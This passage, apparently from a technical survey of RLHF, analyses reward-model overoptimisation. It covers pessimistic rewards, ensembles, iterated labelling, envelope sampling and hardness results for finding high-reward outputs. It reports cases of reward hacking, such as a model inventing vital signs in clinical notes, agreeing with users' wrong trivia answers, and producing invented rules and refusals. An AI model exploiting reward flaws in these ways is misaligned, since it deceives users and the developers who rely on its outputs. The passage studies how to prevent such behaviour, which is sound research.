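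θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − κ · √((φ_π − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π − v))

Here φ_π is the policy's average feature vector, and κ sets the size of the plausible set. The formula needs a reference point, v, because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. The square root measures how unfamiliar the policy's outputs are. If the comparisons vary 1% as much in one direction as in another, the penalty for moving the same distance is ten times larger in the first direction.

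With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the policy with the highest score is at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / n) · √((φ_π* − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π* − v))

The second factor involves only the best policy, as expected from the general argument. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this dependence on n, d and coverage by more than a constant factor. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so a developer can use the formula to see how regret shrinks but not to work out how many comparisons to buy.

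#### Where maximum likelihood fails

The same paper constructs an example where ordinary maximum likelihood fails no matter how large the dataset is. In this example, the true reward is −1 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second.

| Output | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between outputs 1 and 2, and one is between outputs 2 and 3. Output 3 is better, but under Bradley–Terry the labeller still has a 27% chance of choosing output 2. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, because no other comparison provides information about that feature. The policy then picks output 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 in true reward. Averaged over the labeller's possible choices, regret stays above 0.1 for every n.

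Pessimism heavily penalises outputs 1 and 2, because their estimated advantage is based on a single comparison. Output 4 can also be identified as good under pessimism, although no labeller has seen it. Outputs 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, and so do outputs 4 and 3, so each comparison of outputs 1 and 2 is also evidence about how outputs 4 and 3 compare. Regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

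### Ensembles and last-layer estimates

A neural reward model has no simple formula for the set of plausible rewards, so developers need an approximation. One option is to apply the linear formula to the last layer. This requires only one reward model and one d × d matrix, but it treats the features as fixed and correct. If an exploit produces features like those of a good answer, the estimated uncertainty will be low. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker when training changes the features, because the error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for nonlinear rewards includes a term that doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow.

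An ensemble is a set of reward models whose disagreement is used as a measure of uncertainty. The policy can maximise their average score, the average minus a penalty for disagreement, or the lowest score. Larger reward models also reduce overoptimisation, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that a larger one isn't always available, because reward models usually start from extensively pretrained language models.

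Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors they do not share. Suppose five models all overrate D by 2, and each has its own random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 on every output. The lowest of the five scores is on average about 0.35 below their common value, which gives D about 1.65 and C about 0.45, so D still scores far higher. Subtracting the disagreement doesn't help either, because the models disagree no more about D than about C. Shared errors, such as a bias towards long answers, are likely when the models are trained on the same comparisons.

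Experiments with ensembles have had mixed results. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. In a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the true reward, as measured by a held-out gold model, peaked at 1.20 for plain PPO with one reward model, compared with 1.00 for a penalty on disagreement and 0.94 for the average of an ensemble. Wolf and colleagues found that with 70 million parameters, averaging reward models from successive rounds of training was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million, both averaging and taking the lowest score did much better.

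### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps. Best-of-n first finds outputs that the current model scores highly. The reward model then learns to score those outputs lower relative to a reference policy's outputs, while still predicting the human comparisons. The objective is

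minimise over r: E_best-of-n[r] − E_ref[r] + c · (loss on the comparisons)

The comparison loss stops the model from lowering scores that the data support, and c sets how much that loss counts.

They tested PET on Reddit summaries with one-billion-parameter models, using a 32-billion-parameter language model to judge each summary against a human-written one. With best-of-64, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The results with PPO were more striking:

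| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL 9.2) | 7.2% (KL 192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (KL 11.6) | 40.8% (KL 114.0) |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model led to collapse and the pessimistic one did not. But PET's best result was only 0.6 percentage points above that of the usual combination of an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. PET had a clearer advantage on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the score that produced the preference labels also served as the true reward. PET reached 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty.

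The theorem for PET covers best-of-n, not PPO. If the class of reward models includes the true reward, best-of-n with the pessimistic reward performs nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons. Best-of-64 can't exceed a KL divergence of 3.17, whereas the PPO policy reached 114, so PPO could reach many outputs that PET is unlikely to have found and penalised. PPO's good result is encouraging evidence, but the theorem does not explain it.

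#### An imitation loss as pessimism

DPO has no separate reward model to make pessimistic, but adding an imitation loss has the same effect. Zhihan Liu and colleagues proved this in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), starting from a worst-case objective like PET's with a KL penalty added. The tilted policy π for a reward r has a penalised reward of β log Z(x), and r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z(x). Subtracting the average reward of the reference outputs cancels the log Z terms:

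β log Z(x) − E_ref[r(x, y)] = −β · E_ref[log π(y | x)] + constant

The right-hand side is β times the ordinary loss for imitating the reference outputs, so the objective becomes the DPO loss plus an imitation loss. The added term also addresses the weakness that Rafailov and colleagues identified in DPO, which can reach its lowest loss while moving nearly all probability to a response that no labeller saw. The imitation loss heavily penalises this if the reference outputs come from the comparison data.

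The method did not improve on DPO in tests by Xu and colleagues. It won 34.0% of comparisons with human summaries, while DPO won 38.8%. On film reviews, it scored 93.5% and DPO scored 95.0%. These results are weak evidence against the method because the models were small and were trained by the developers of a competing method.

### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

Pessimism can be too cautious when every output's reward is uncertain. The policy with the highest worst-case reward may then spread its probability widely and give up most of the available gain. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise worst-case regret, where regret is how much less reward the policy gets than the best policy under the same plausible reward function.

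They assume that the learned rewards for a prompt may be wrong by a total of at most δ. Maximising the worst-case reward then means maximising

E_π[r] − δ · (the largest probability that π gives any output)

This penalty does not depend on which output the reward model ranks first. The policy that minimises worst-case regret instead gives each runner-up whose score exceeds a threshold a probability proportional to the excess, and gives the remaining probability to the top-scoring output. As δ grows, the threshold falls and the policy spreads probability over more outputs.

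The four-output example shows the trade-off. If δ is 2, just enough to allow for the error on D, the worst-case-reward policy splits its probability equally between B, C and D, for a true reward of 0.43. The worst-case-regret policy returns D 85% of the time and C otherwise, for a true reward of 0.12. But if the reward model had instead underrated D, which was really worth 4, the first policy would fall short of the best possible reward by 2.23 and the second by 0.48. Worst-case regret penalises missing an excellent output as heavily as producing a bad one, so it's a poor choice for a developer whose main concern is preventing harmful outputs.

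The regret objective does better than the worst-case-reward objective when the learned reward ranks outputs reliably. Wang and colleagues prove that if the ranking is entirely correct, the regret objective always gives at least as much true reward. In their main experiment, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The worst-case-reward method peaked at 0.79, well below PPO and well below the regret method's 1.43. However, the policy had only half a billion parameters, and the researchers tuned the settings with a stronger reward model, which many developers wouldn't have.

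### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

When the set of comparisons is fixed, pessimism can limit the harm from the reward model's errors. New comparisons can correct those errors, especially if the outputs come from the policy that is exploiting them. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all the human feedback before training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Collecting feedback during training let people mark such behaviour down as it appeared.

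In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy against it. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a gold model as the labeller. In each round, they added comparisons on 1,000 prompts and trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO and a very weak KL penalty. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and varied three choices.

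The choice of data mattered most. Training the reward model on all comparisons collected so far gave the highest gold scores, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, was less effective but still much better than a single round. In the first round, the gold score fell below the base model's level beyond a KL divergence of about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive with all three ways of combining data.

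By the fourth round, keeping the data from every round has increased the reward model's training set from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons, so part of the advantage probably comes from having more data. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed at least about 2,000 comparisons, so this increase would be expected to help regardless of which policy wrote the outputs. The latest-only condition is better evidence that fresh outputs help, because the amount of data stays the same.

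Restarting each round from the base model was the most reliable option. Continuing from the previous policy carried over its flaws and left less variety to explore. Policies trained this way overoptimised in the second round, and their average gold scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between the previous policy and the point where that policy had started led to steady improvement, but did not fix the worst runs.

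The method of combining reward models from different rounds made little difference at the smaller size. With most methods, gains levelled off after three rounds, and every configuration still showed some overoptimisation after four.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Each round of iterated RLHF needs a new batch of labels and a new training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs a developer who can afford only one small batch should label. The base model's outputs rarely show the errors that matter. In the four-output example, a labeller would see D once in 100 samples from the base model, but 93 times in 100 from the policy tilted at β = 0.2.

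Their method, envelope sampling, comes from a bound on regret. Suppose the developer draws outputs from a distribution ρ, uses the labels to correct the judge's reward to r̂, and then tilts the base model by r̂. Regret on the KL-penalised true reward is at most

(1/2β) · C(ρ) · Var_ρ(r* − r̂)

The variance is the remaining error on the labelled distribution. C(ρ) is the largest likelihood ratio between ρ and any policy the developer might, or would want to, end up with, given a set of plausible rewards.

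Let m(y) be the highest probability that tilting by any plausible reward could give output y. The distribution ρ that minimises C(ρ) is the envelope, which is proportional to m. To see this, note that C(ρ) is by definition at least m(y)/ρ(y), so m(y) ≤ C(ρ) · ρ(y) for every y. Since ρ sums to 1, adding this up over all outputs shows that C(ρ) is at least the sum of m(y), and the envelope achieves exactly that value. Under the envelope, an output is likely to be labelled if some plausible reward would make the trained policy produce it often.

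Dandapanthula and colleagues count a reward as plausible if it is close to the judge's original scores. The envelope is then the policy optimised against the original judge, with extra weight on outputs that are still rare under that policy. A developer can sample from the envelope by generating outputs with the optimised policy and accepting the rarer ones more often. The researchers acknowledge that a developer typically cannot verify that the true reward is close to the judge's scores.

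In one experiment, a four-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. A stronger language model gave eight notes reference scores, and another used those scores to rewrite the judge's rubric.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
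|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but it barely improved on the untrained model.

The other experiment used trivia questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before tilting by the judge's scores and 37.7% afterwards. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on base-model answers, but fell to 2.1% when envelope samples were used instead.

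A fairer baseline is to label ordinary samples from the judge-optimised policy, which amounts to one round of iterated RLHF. This reduced the trivia error rate to 4.8% with the same number of labels. On clinical notes, in a shorter training run, it did at least as well as envelope sampling, with one severe fabrication in 192 notes against four and a quality score of 0.680 against 0.666. Most of the benefit therefore came from labelling the optimised policy's outputs.

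The extra weight on rare outputs matters more when the judge overrates several bad outputs by different amounts. In one simulation, the judge gave four bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 1, tilting multiplies the first output's probability by a factor about 20 times as large as the second's and 665 times as large as the fourth's. Samples from the optimised policy would mostly reveal the first error, and the others could appear once the developer had corrected it.

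### Does sampling from the current policy explore enough?

Labelling the current policy's outputs is a greedy strategy because it doesn't target outputs whose reward is uncertain. Theorists disagree about whether it is enough. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* defends the greedy approach. In each round of the procedure it studies, the learner samples outputs from the current policy, collects a preference, refits the reward model to all the data and tilts the original base model towards outputs with higher reward under the refitted model.

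The paper measures regret as how much worse the reward model's top-ranked output is than the truly best one. It proves that total regret over all rounds stays finite, however long the process runs. If the comparisons come only from the base model, expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

The proof relies on two facts. First, under the paper's assumptions, any reward function that picks the wrong output predicts preferences measurably worse than the true one, so the chance of selecting that function falls exponentially with more data. Second, the policy never stops exploring completely. If rewards lie between −B and B, tilting multiplies an output's probability by at least exp(−2B/β), so everything the base model can produce remains possible. This lower bound on the multiplier can be extremely small, about 4 in 10^18 when B = 1 and β = 0.05.

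These results seem to conflict with the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues, in which regret can't shrink faster than 1/√n. They differ because the lower bound uses problems in which the gap between the best output and its rival narrows as n grows, whereas the greedy analysis assumes a fixed minimum gap between the best output and every alternative, for every prompt and every reward function in the class. Taken literally, that assumption is false for language, since changing one word often makes almost no difference to quality. But confusing two nearly equal answers adds very little regret, so this isn't the most serious objection.

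The example in which maximum likelihood fails also differs in that it has only one informative comparison, however large the dataset grows. If outputs 2 and 3 appeared in a fixed share of comparisons, more data would correct the mistake. Under the greedy paper's assumptions, every pair of outputs that the base model can produce eventually appears.

Even if the judge's errors are eventually corrected, this can take a very long time. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of labels needed when the labelled outputs are sampled from the base model and correcting one output's score reveals nothing about the others. Suppose the base model produces 100 different bad outputs with a total probability of 0.1%, and the judge overrates all of them. After 84,000 labels, there is still a 90% chance that enough errors remain for strong optimisation to exploit. Envelope sampling would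 have a 90% chance of finding all 100 with about 1,400 labels. A finite bound on total regret doesn't rule out such a long delay, because the bound can be enormous.

That lower bound applies to sampling from the base model, not from a policy that changes in response to feedback. Greedy sampling finds overrated outputs quickly, because optimisation makes them common, but it can miss good outputs that the reward model underrates. If the reward model scores a rare but excellent answer below average, training makes that answer rarer. The learner can then find it only by chance, unless it can infer the answer's quality from labels on other outputs, as it did for output 4 in the linear example.

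In *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a learner that observes noisy rewards directly instead of comparisons. They measure regret by the learner's distance from the ideal tilted policy, and show that regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their general bound, which covers greedy sampling, includes a factor of exp(C/β), where C is the range of the rewards. For C = 1 and β = 0.05, this factor is about 485 million. It disappears if the learner favours outputs whose reward might be high, or if it draws a plausible reward function at random in each round and samples from the corresponding policy. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that greedy sampling actually incurs that much regret.

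Greedy collection is therefore a reasonable default when the base model produces good answers fairly often, or when labels on common outputs are informative about rare ones. Deliberate exploration becomes more valuable as β shrinks and good outputs become rarer. Even the strongest result for greedy methods covers only what the reward model learns, and it assumes that someone can find the top-ranked output among all those the base model could produce.

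## Why finding high-reward sequences can be computationally infeasible

A developer who can judge every output correctly still has to find the good ones. Labelling outputs takes people's time and sampling them takes computing time, and a method can use few labels but many samples, or the reverse.

### The sampling-oracle model

Foster and colleagues count labels and computation separately. Their learner receives prompts, draws outputs and requests labels, each a noisy score whose average is the true reward. It must return a policy whose KL-penalised true reward is within ε of the best possible. They use the number of outputs drawn as a proxy for computation, since each output takes at least one step to produce.

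The learner can't read the model's weights. It finds out about outputs only by querying a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns one output together with its features φ, a list of d numbers that describe the output. In the weak version of the oracle, every sample comes from the base model. In the strong version, the learner also chooses a parameter vector θ and receives a sample from

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y)/β)

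This is the tilted policy for the reward θ · φ. The class includes language models in which training changes only the last layer. Foster and colleagues assume that the best penalised policy also has this form, for some unknown θ*. The strong oracle gives the learner exact samples from tilted policies, which are usually hard to get, so impossibility results that hold even with this oracle are more convincing.

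The cost of searching depends on the coverage coefficient, the largest likelihood ratio between the best penalised policy and the base model:

C = max π*ᵦ(y | x) / π₀(y | x), over all prompts x and outputs y

The coefficient is roughly the number of base samples needed to find an output that the best policy favours. In the four-output example, tilting the base model by the true reward at β = 0.2 raises the probability of C from 19% to 67%, so the coefficient is about 3.5. It can be far larger for long outputs, because a ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps multiplies to about a million. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the coefficient is at most exp(R/β).

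Few labels can be enough even when coverage is poor. Online DPO follows the greedy strategy from the previous section, labelling a pair of outputs from its current policy in each round, so it draws no more samples than it labels. But Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can need about C labels even when there are only a few features, because it finds good outputs only by chance.

Their alternative, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), adds a bonus to the training loss that encourages unfamiliar outputs. XPO needs about d²/ε² labels however poor the coverage is. With 10 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, while online DPO could need a million if C is a million. However, the bonus makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues did not know whether any algorithm could minimise it in a reasonable time.

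### A response that only sampling can find

The first theorem by Foster and colleagues shows that no method in this model can avoid the cost of poor coverage. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a prompt has Y possible responses. A learner that reliably gets close to the best policy must either buy at least Y/8 labels or draw at least a constant times

min(exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C)

samples. For a paragraph of text, labelling an eighth of all possible responses is out of the question.

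In the proof, one hidden response has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. The base model returns a "null" response almost every time and the hidden response with a small probability p. The hidden response's feature vector is a random unit vector θ*, while every other response's feature vector is zero, so seeing the null response gives no information about θ*.

The learner can draw from the base model until the hidden response appears, which takes about 1/p samples, or it can look for a θ that makes the response more common. Tilting multiplies the odds of that response by exp(θ · θ*/β), which is enormous if θ points in the right direction. But in a high-dimensional space, a random θ is nearly always almost perpendicular to θ*, which makes the exponent much smaller than if the two were aligned.

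When β = 0.05, d = 8,000 and p is about one in 22,000, a typical guess at θ has an inner product with θ* of magnitude about 0.011, so it changes the odds of the hidden response against the null one by at most a quarter. Making the two equally likely requires an inner product of 0.5, which a random direction achieves with probability below e^−1000. Sampling from the base model therefore works about as well as guessing θ, and takes about 22,000 draws. All three terms in the bound also equal about 22,000 here. Once the response appears, the learner can read θ* from its features and confirm its reward with one label.

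A learner that stops before finding the hidden response does badly. It can only guess which of Y − 1 candidates is the hidden one, while the best policy has a penalised reward of about 0.5.

Drawing 22,000 samples is feasible, but the number required rises steeply as β shrinks relative to the range of the rewards. Halving β to 0.025 raises the exp(1/(2β)) term to about 485 million. The whole bound rises with this term if coverage is that poor and there are at least 64,000 features.

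This theorem counts queries, so it doesn't rely on any assumption about computational hardness and would hold even if the learner had unlimited computing power between queries. It does require that the learner have access only to samples and features. Foster and colleagues note that exact log probabilities, which developers usually have for their own models, might provide more information. They would in this construction, because the null response's probability under π_θ depends on θ · θ*. A learner could recover θ* in 8,000 queries by testing one coordinate of θ at a time. For small β, that is exponentially fewer queries than a learner limited to samples and features would need.

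### Why a cleverer training loss is not enough

The second theorem concerns learners that have plenty of time to sample. It applies to a learner if every output it sends for labelling is a fresh sample from some policy in the class it is training. Foster and colleagues call such a learner "proper". Any method that repeatedly minimises a loss over the class and labels samples from the resulting policy is proper, whatever the loss. Examples include online DPO, XPO and other variants of DPO with exploration bonuses.

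The theorem relies on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the conjecture that even algorithms that use random choices need exponential time to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-variable conditions. If the conjecture holds, no proper learner can do both of the following for every problem in the class:

- use a number of labels that is polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure
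- run in time polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ

The second allowance gives the learner enough time to draw base samples until it has found a good output many times over, because the coverage coefficient is at most exp(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

#### The reduction from Max-k-DNF

The proof shows that a fast, label-efficient proper learner would also solve Max-k-DNF, the problem of assigning values to true-or-false variables so that as many clauses as possible hold. Each clause lists required values for up to k variables and holds only if all of them match. Under the hypothesis, even getting within a large factor of the best assignment is hard.

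Foster and colleagues turn the puzzle into a single prompt with one response for each of the puzzle's m clauses, plus a null response with no features and a reward of 0. The base model returns the null response almost every time, and each clause's response with probability e^(−1/β)/m. The features of a clause's response are +1/k for each variable the clause requires to be true, −1/k for each it requires to be false, and 0 elsewhere. Each entry of θ lies between −1 and 1, and its sign can stand for true or false, so every θ encodes an assignment. The true reward uses the θ* that encodes the best assignment.

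If θ matches a clause completely, θ · φ equals 1. Tilting then multiplies the clause's weight by exp(1/β), raising it from its tiny base probability to 1/m. A single wrong sign lowers θ · φ by at least 1/k. For a puzzle with k = 10 in which some assignment satisfies every clause, the proof sets β at about 0.0036, so one wrong sign cuts the clause's weight by a factor of at least 16¹⁰, about a trillion.

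The share of a policy's responses that are not null is therefore about equal to the share of clauses its parameters satisfy. If they satisfy one clause in a million, a learner with 1,000 labels will almost certainly use them all on null responses, which carry no information about θ*. To get useful labels, it has to find parameters that satisfy a much larger share of the clauses, which means approximately solving the puzzle. The argument weakens as the number of labels grows, because a learner with more labels can get useful ones from an assignment that satisfies fewer clauses.

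#### Which methods the theorem covers

Online DPO is proper, but it fails the first requirement in the worst case because it can need too many labels. XPO meets the first requirement, so if the hypothesis is true, it must fail the second, and no implementation of it can run in polynomial time on every problem of this kind. This answers the question Xie and colleagues left open. The proof also works when the learner has access to exact log probabilities, so the theorem avoids the weakness of the hidden-response construction.

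The theorem depends on the restriction on what the learner may label. In the puzzle, a learner has time to draw about exp(1/β) base samples and see the features of every clause, but a proper learner can't then send only the informative samples for labelling. Envelope sampling, described in the previous section, falls outside the theorem because it selects among generated outputs before anyone labels them. SpannerSampling, an algorithm by Foster and colleagues that uses few labels and, when coverage is good, a manageable number of samples, also falls outside it.

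### Related problems that are also hard

#### Imitating good samples

After finding good samples, a developer still has to train a model to produce more like them. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for autoregressive linear models, which choose each token with probability proportional to exp(θ · φ) for fixed features φ. If some model in the class matches the target distribution exactly, ordinary next-token training finds a close match efficiently.

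Often no model in the class matches the target distribution. Foster and colleagues show that tilting a model in the class by a reward that is linear in its features can produce a policy that the class can't represent. The learner then aims to get close to the best model in the class. The error is the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two models give to whole outputs. Next-token training can end with an error about H times that of the best model, where H is the output length. With unlimited computation, a learner could reduce that factor to a constant.

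Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time learner can't always find high-reward sequences, under the standard cryptographic assumption that learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, each example is a string of random bits plus one extra bit, which records whether a secret subset of the string contains an odd number of ones. If the extra bit were always right, simple algebra would reveal the subset, but it is sometimes wrong, and no known method finds the subset quickly despite the errors. The proof spreads the information in the extra bit across the H tokens of an output, so that each token looks almost like a coin flip given the tokens before it.

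Under the assumption, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee a factor of exp((log H)^(1−c)), for any fixed c above zero. This factor grows more slowly than any power of H, so the theorem doesn't rule out a polynomial-time learner with a factor of √H. For H = 1,000 and c = 0.5, the two factors are about 14 and 32. The theorem doesn't apply when the learner has access to the target's exact next-token probabilities, as it often does when a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. It also doesn't show that tilted policies are among the hard targets.

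#### Simple value functions

Search would be easier if the learner could predict how well each partial output will turn out. In reinforcement learning, the action-value function q^π(s, a) gives the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following policy π. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, Karimi and Tan (2025) ask whether search becomes easy when this function is linear in known features for every policy in some chosen set. They also give the learner a simulator that can start from any state, much as a language model can continue any piece of text.

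Even with this help, the problem is hard. For a set of policies that always take the highest-scoring action, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in the set is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Softmax policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. For these policies, Karimi and Tan prove that any algorithm needs time nearly exponential in the cube root of d, assuming the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis.

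The hard cases need only two actions per step, and their number of steps is proportional to the cube root of d. Trying every sequence of actions would therefore also take time exponential in that cube root, so knowing that the values are linear saves very little time. But if the values are linear for all policies, not only those in the chosen set, efficient algorithms exist for a learner with a simulator.

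#### Planning for the worst case

Pessimism scores a policy by its worst plausible reward. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies how much computation a similar objective requires. In a robust bandit, the learner chooses an action, and an adversary then picks the distribution of outcomes from those the true hypothesis allows. The learner doesn't know this hypothesis, but tries to match the highest reward that an action can guarantee under it.

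This has an efficient solution when actions and outcomes lie in Euclidean balls and the rewards and constraints are linear. Small changes make it NP-hard:

- replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability vectors of a given length
- replacing the ball of actions with a shape with flat sides, such as a cube
- letting the action change how the constraints depend on the outcome

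In the cube case, each coordinate of the action stands for a point in a network, and the guaranteed reward rises with the sum of squared differences between the coordinates of linked points. The best action lies at a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is −1 or 1. Each corner divides the points into two groups, and the best corner has the most links between the groups. Finding that division is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard.

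For each of these changes, Kosoy and Pathak prove that if a fast learner's average loss per round fell to zero at a polynomial rate, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm. This is because choosing the best action is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis.

Their final example shows that learning can be hard even when choosing the best action is easy. In each round, the learner picks k points from a network of n points and earns the fraction of pairs among them that are linked. The hypothesis guarantees that every pair in one secret group of k points is linked, so a learner who knew the group would pick it. If the adversary shows the same network in every round, a learner with low regret must find k points that are all linked to one another. This is the clique problem, which is also NP-hard. With 100 points and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion possible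 groups. Unlike the learner in the hidden-response problem, which lacks information until the right sample appears, this learner sees the entire network after one round but lacks the time to search it.

### Accurate rewards and worst cases

The learners in these theorems receive no misleading feedback about quality. Foster and colleagues' labels average to the true reward, Karimi and Tan's simulator returns true rewards, and Kosoy and Pathak's learner knows the reward function exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues don't use rewards in their main result. The theorems therefore concern the difficulty of search, which a better reward model would not remove. Better search would not fix a faulty reward model either, as the four-output example showed.

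The results also describe worst cases, each showing that no efficient method succeeds on every problem in some class. The hard problems used to prove them may be nothing like writing an essay or fixing a program. The hidden response shares no features with any other response, whereas a nearly correct mathematical proof has much in common with a correct one. Similarly, software routinely solves large 3-SAT instances from engineering, although the general problem is NP-complete. Foster and colleagues also cite several experiments in which pretrained models produced good answers to tasks of interest reasonably often.

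The coverage bound is the most relevant to practice because the reasoning behind it is simple. If good answers are extremely rare under the base model, and neither the features nor the scores of other answers help locate them, a method that relies on sampling has to draw a great many outputs to find one. Whether a real task meets these conditions depends on the base model as well as the task.

### Are exploits equally hard to find?

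Computational hardness may give developers some protection from reward hacking, because outputs that exploit the reward model can also be too hard to find. The hidden-response proof applies to any reward function, so if the reward model gives its top score to a bad hidden response, the learner needs just as many samples to find it as it would to find a good one.

Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to any text containing one particular 20-digit number. A random 20-digit string has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of matching it, and a partial match doesn't raise the score, so ordinary training would almost certainly never discover the flaw. The search by Kwa and colleagues for high-scoring text is consistent with this, since the best sequence they found was so improbable that the language model would essentially never have written it.

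Most of the exploits in the experiments described earlier were much easier to find. A reward model that overrates long answers gives a slightly higher score for each extra sentence, so training can move towards the exploit in small steps. Even the elaborate strategy of invented rules and refusals in the study by Liu and colleagues emerged in an ordinary training run.

Exploits can also be easier to find than good answers because there are more of them. Suppose the base model produces a good answer once in a billion samples. Suppose also that the reward model has 10,000 separate flaws that earn the same high score, and the base model triggers each one once in a billion samples. The chance of triggering at least one flaw is then about one in 100,000 per sample. In 100,000 samples, the search has a 63% chance of finding an exploit and a 0.01% chance of finding the good answer. The difficulty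 of searching then harms the developer, because the search will probably miss the good answer but find an exploit.

The theorem about proper learners does not limit the optimiser here, because it applies only to methods that use few labels. A reward model can score every sample with little compute, so the optimiser does not need to restrict how many labels it uses. The only remaining limit is the coverage bound, which is weak unless β is small. For example, with learned rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.2, a few hundred base samples are usually enough to imitate the tilted policy.

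A worst-case theorem can't show that a particular reward model's mistakes are hard to find either. Cryptographers choose problems they believe are hard in typical cases, but nobody chooses a reward model's mistakes that way, and a developer can't easily tell whether the remaining ones are hard to find. Any protection from weak search also disappears when a developer improves the search. A cap on the likelihood ratio is more dependable because it keeps rare exploits rare even if a better search could find them immediately.

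## What makes finding high-reward sequences feasible

If the learned reward has a limited range, the KL penalty caps the likelihood ratio between the tilted policy and the base policy. This cap also limits how many base samples are needed to imitate the tilted policy, so search takes little compute when the cap is low.

### When the reward has a limited range

Tilting multiplies an output's probability by exp(r/β)/Z. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R. The numerator is then at most exp(R/β). Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's outputs, and every term in that average is at least 1, so Z is at least 1 as well. Therefore

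πᵦ(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≤ exp(R/β)

Rejection sampling uses this bound to sample exactly from the tilted policy. It draws an output from the base model, keeps it with probability exp((r − R)/β), and otherwise draws again. The expected number of draws is exp(R/β)/Z, which is also at most exp(R/β).

For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound depends on β as follows:

| β | Largest possible likelihood ratio | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million output |
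|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | no limit |

At β = 0.5, search takes very little compute but also achieves little. A good answer that the base model gives once in 1,000 attempts can appear at most 0.74% of the time after tilting. At β = 0.1, a researcher could make 22,000 draws for a few prompts, but a chatbot could not make that many for every reply. At β = 0.05, the bound does not help show that search is either practical or safe.

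The expected number of draws can be far lower than the earlier bound. If the base model produces top-scoring outputs with probability p, then Z is at least p · exp(R/β), so the expected number of draws is at most 1/p, however small β is. When p is 5%, that is at most 20 draws. In the four-output example at β = 0.2, where the top score is 2, the earlier bound is 22,000 draws. Rejection sampling needs about 94 on average, because the top-scoring output, D, makes up 1% of the base model's outputs.

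The bound holds for outputs of any length, even though the likelihood ratio is a product over tokens. But it applies only to the exact tilted policy, and a policy trained by gradient steps can exceed it. Bradley–Terry scores also have no fixed range, so a developer who wants the bound has to clip them.

### Learning the reward from few labels

Rejection sampling requires a score for every draw, which is too expensive when the scores come from people. Foster and colleagues designed SpannerSampling, an algorithm that learns the reward from a small number of labels and draws all its outputs from the base model. It works in the setting of their hardness results, where each output has d known features and differences in true reward are linear in those features.

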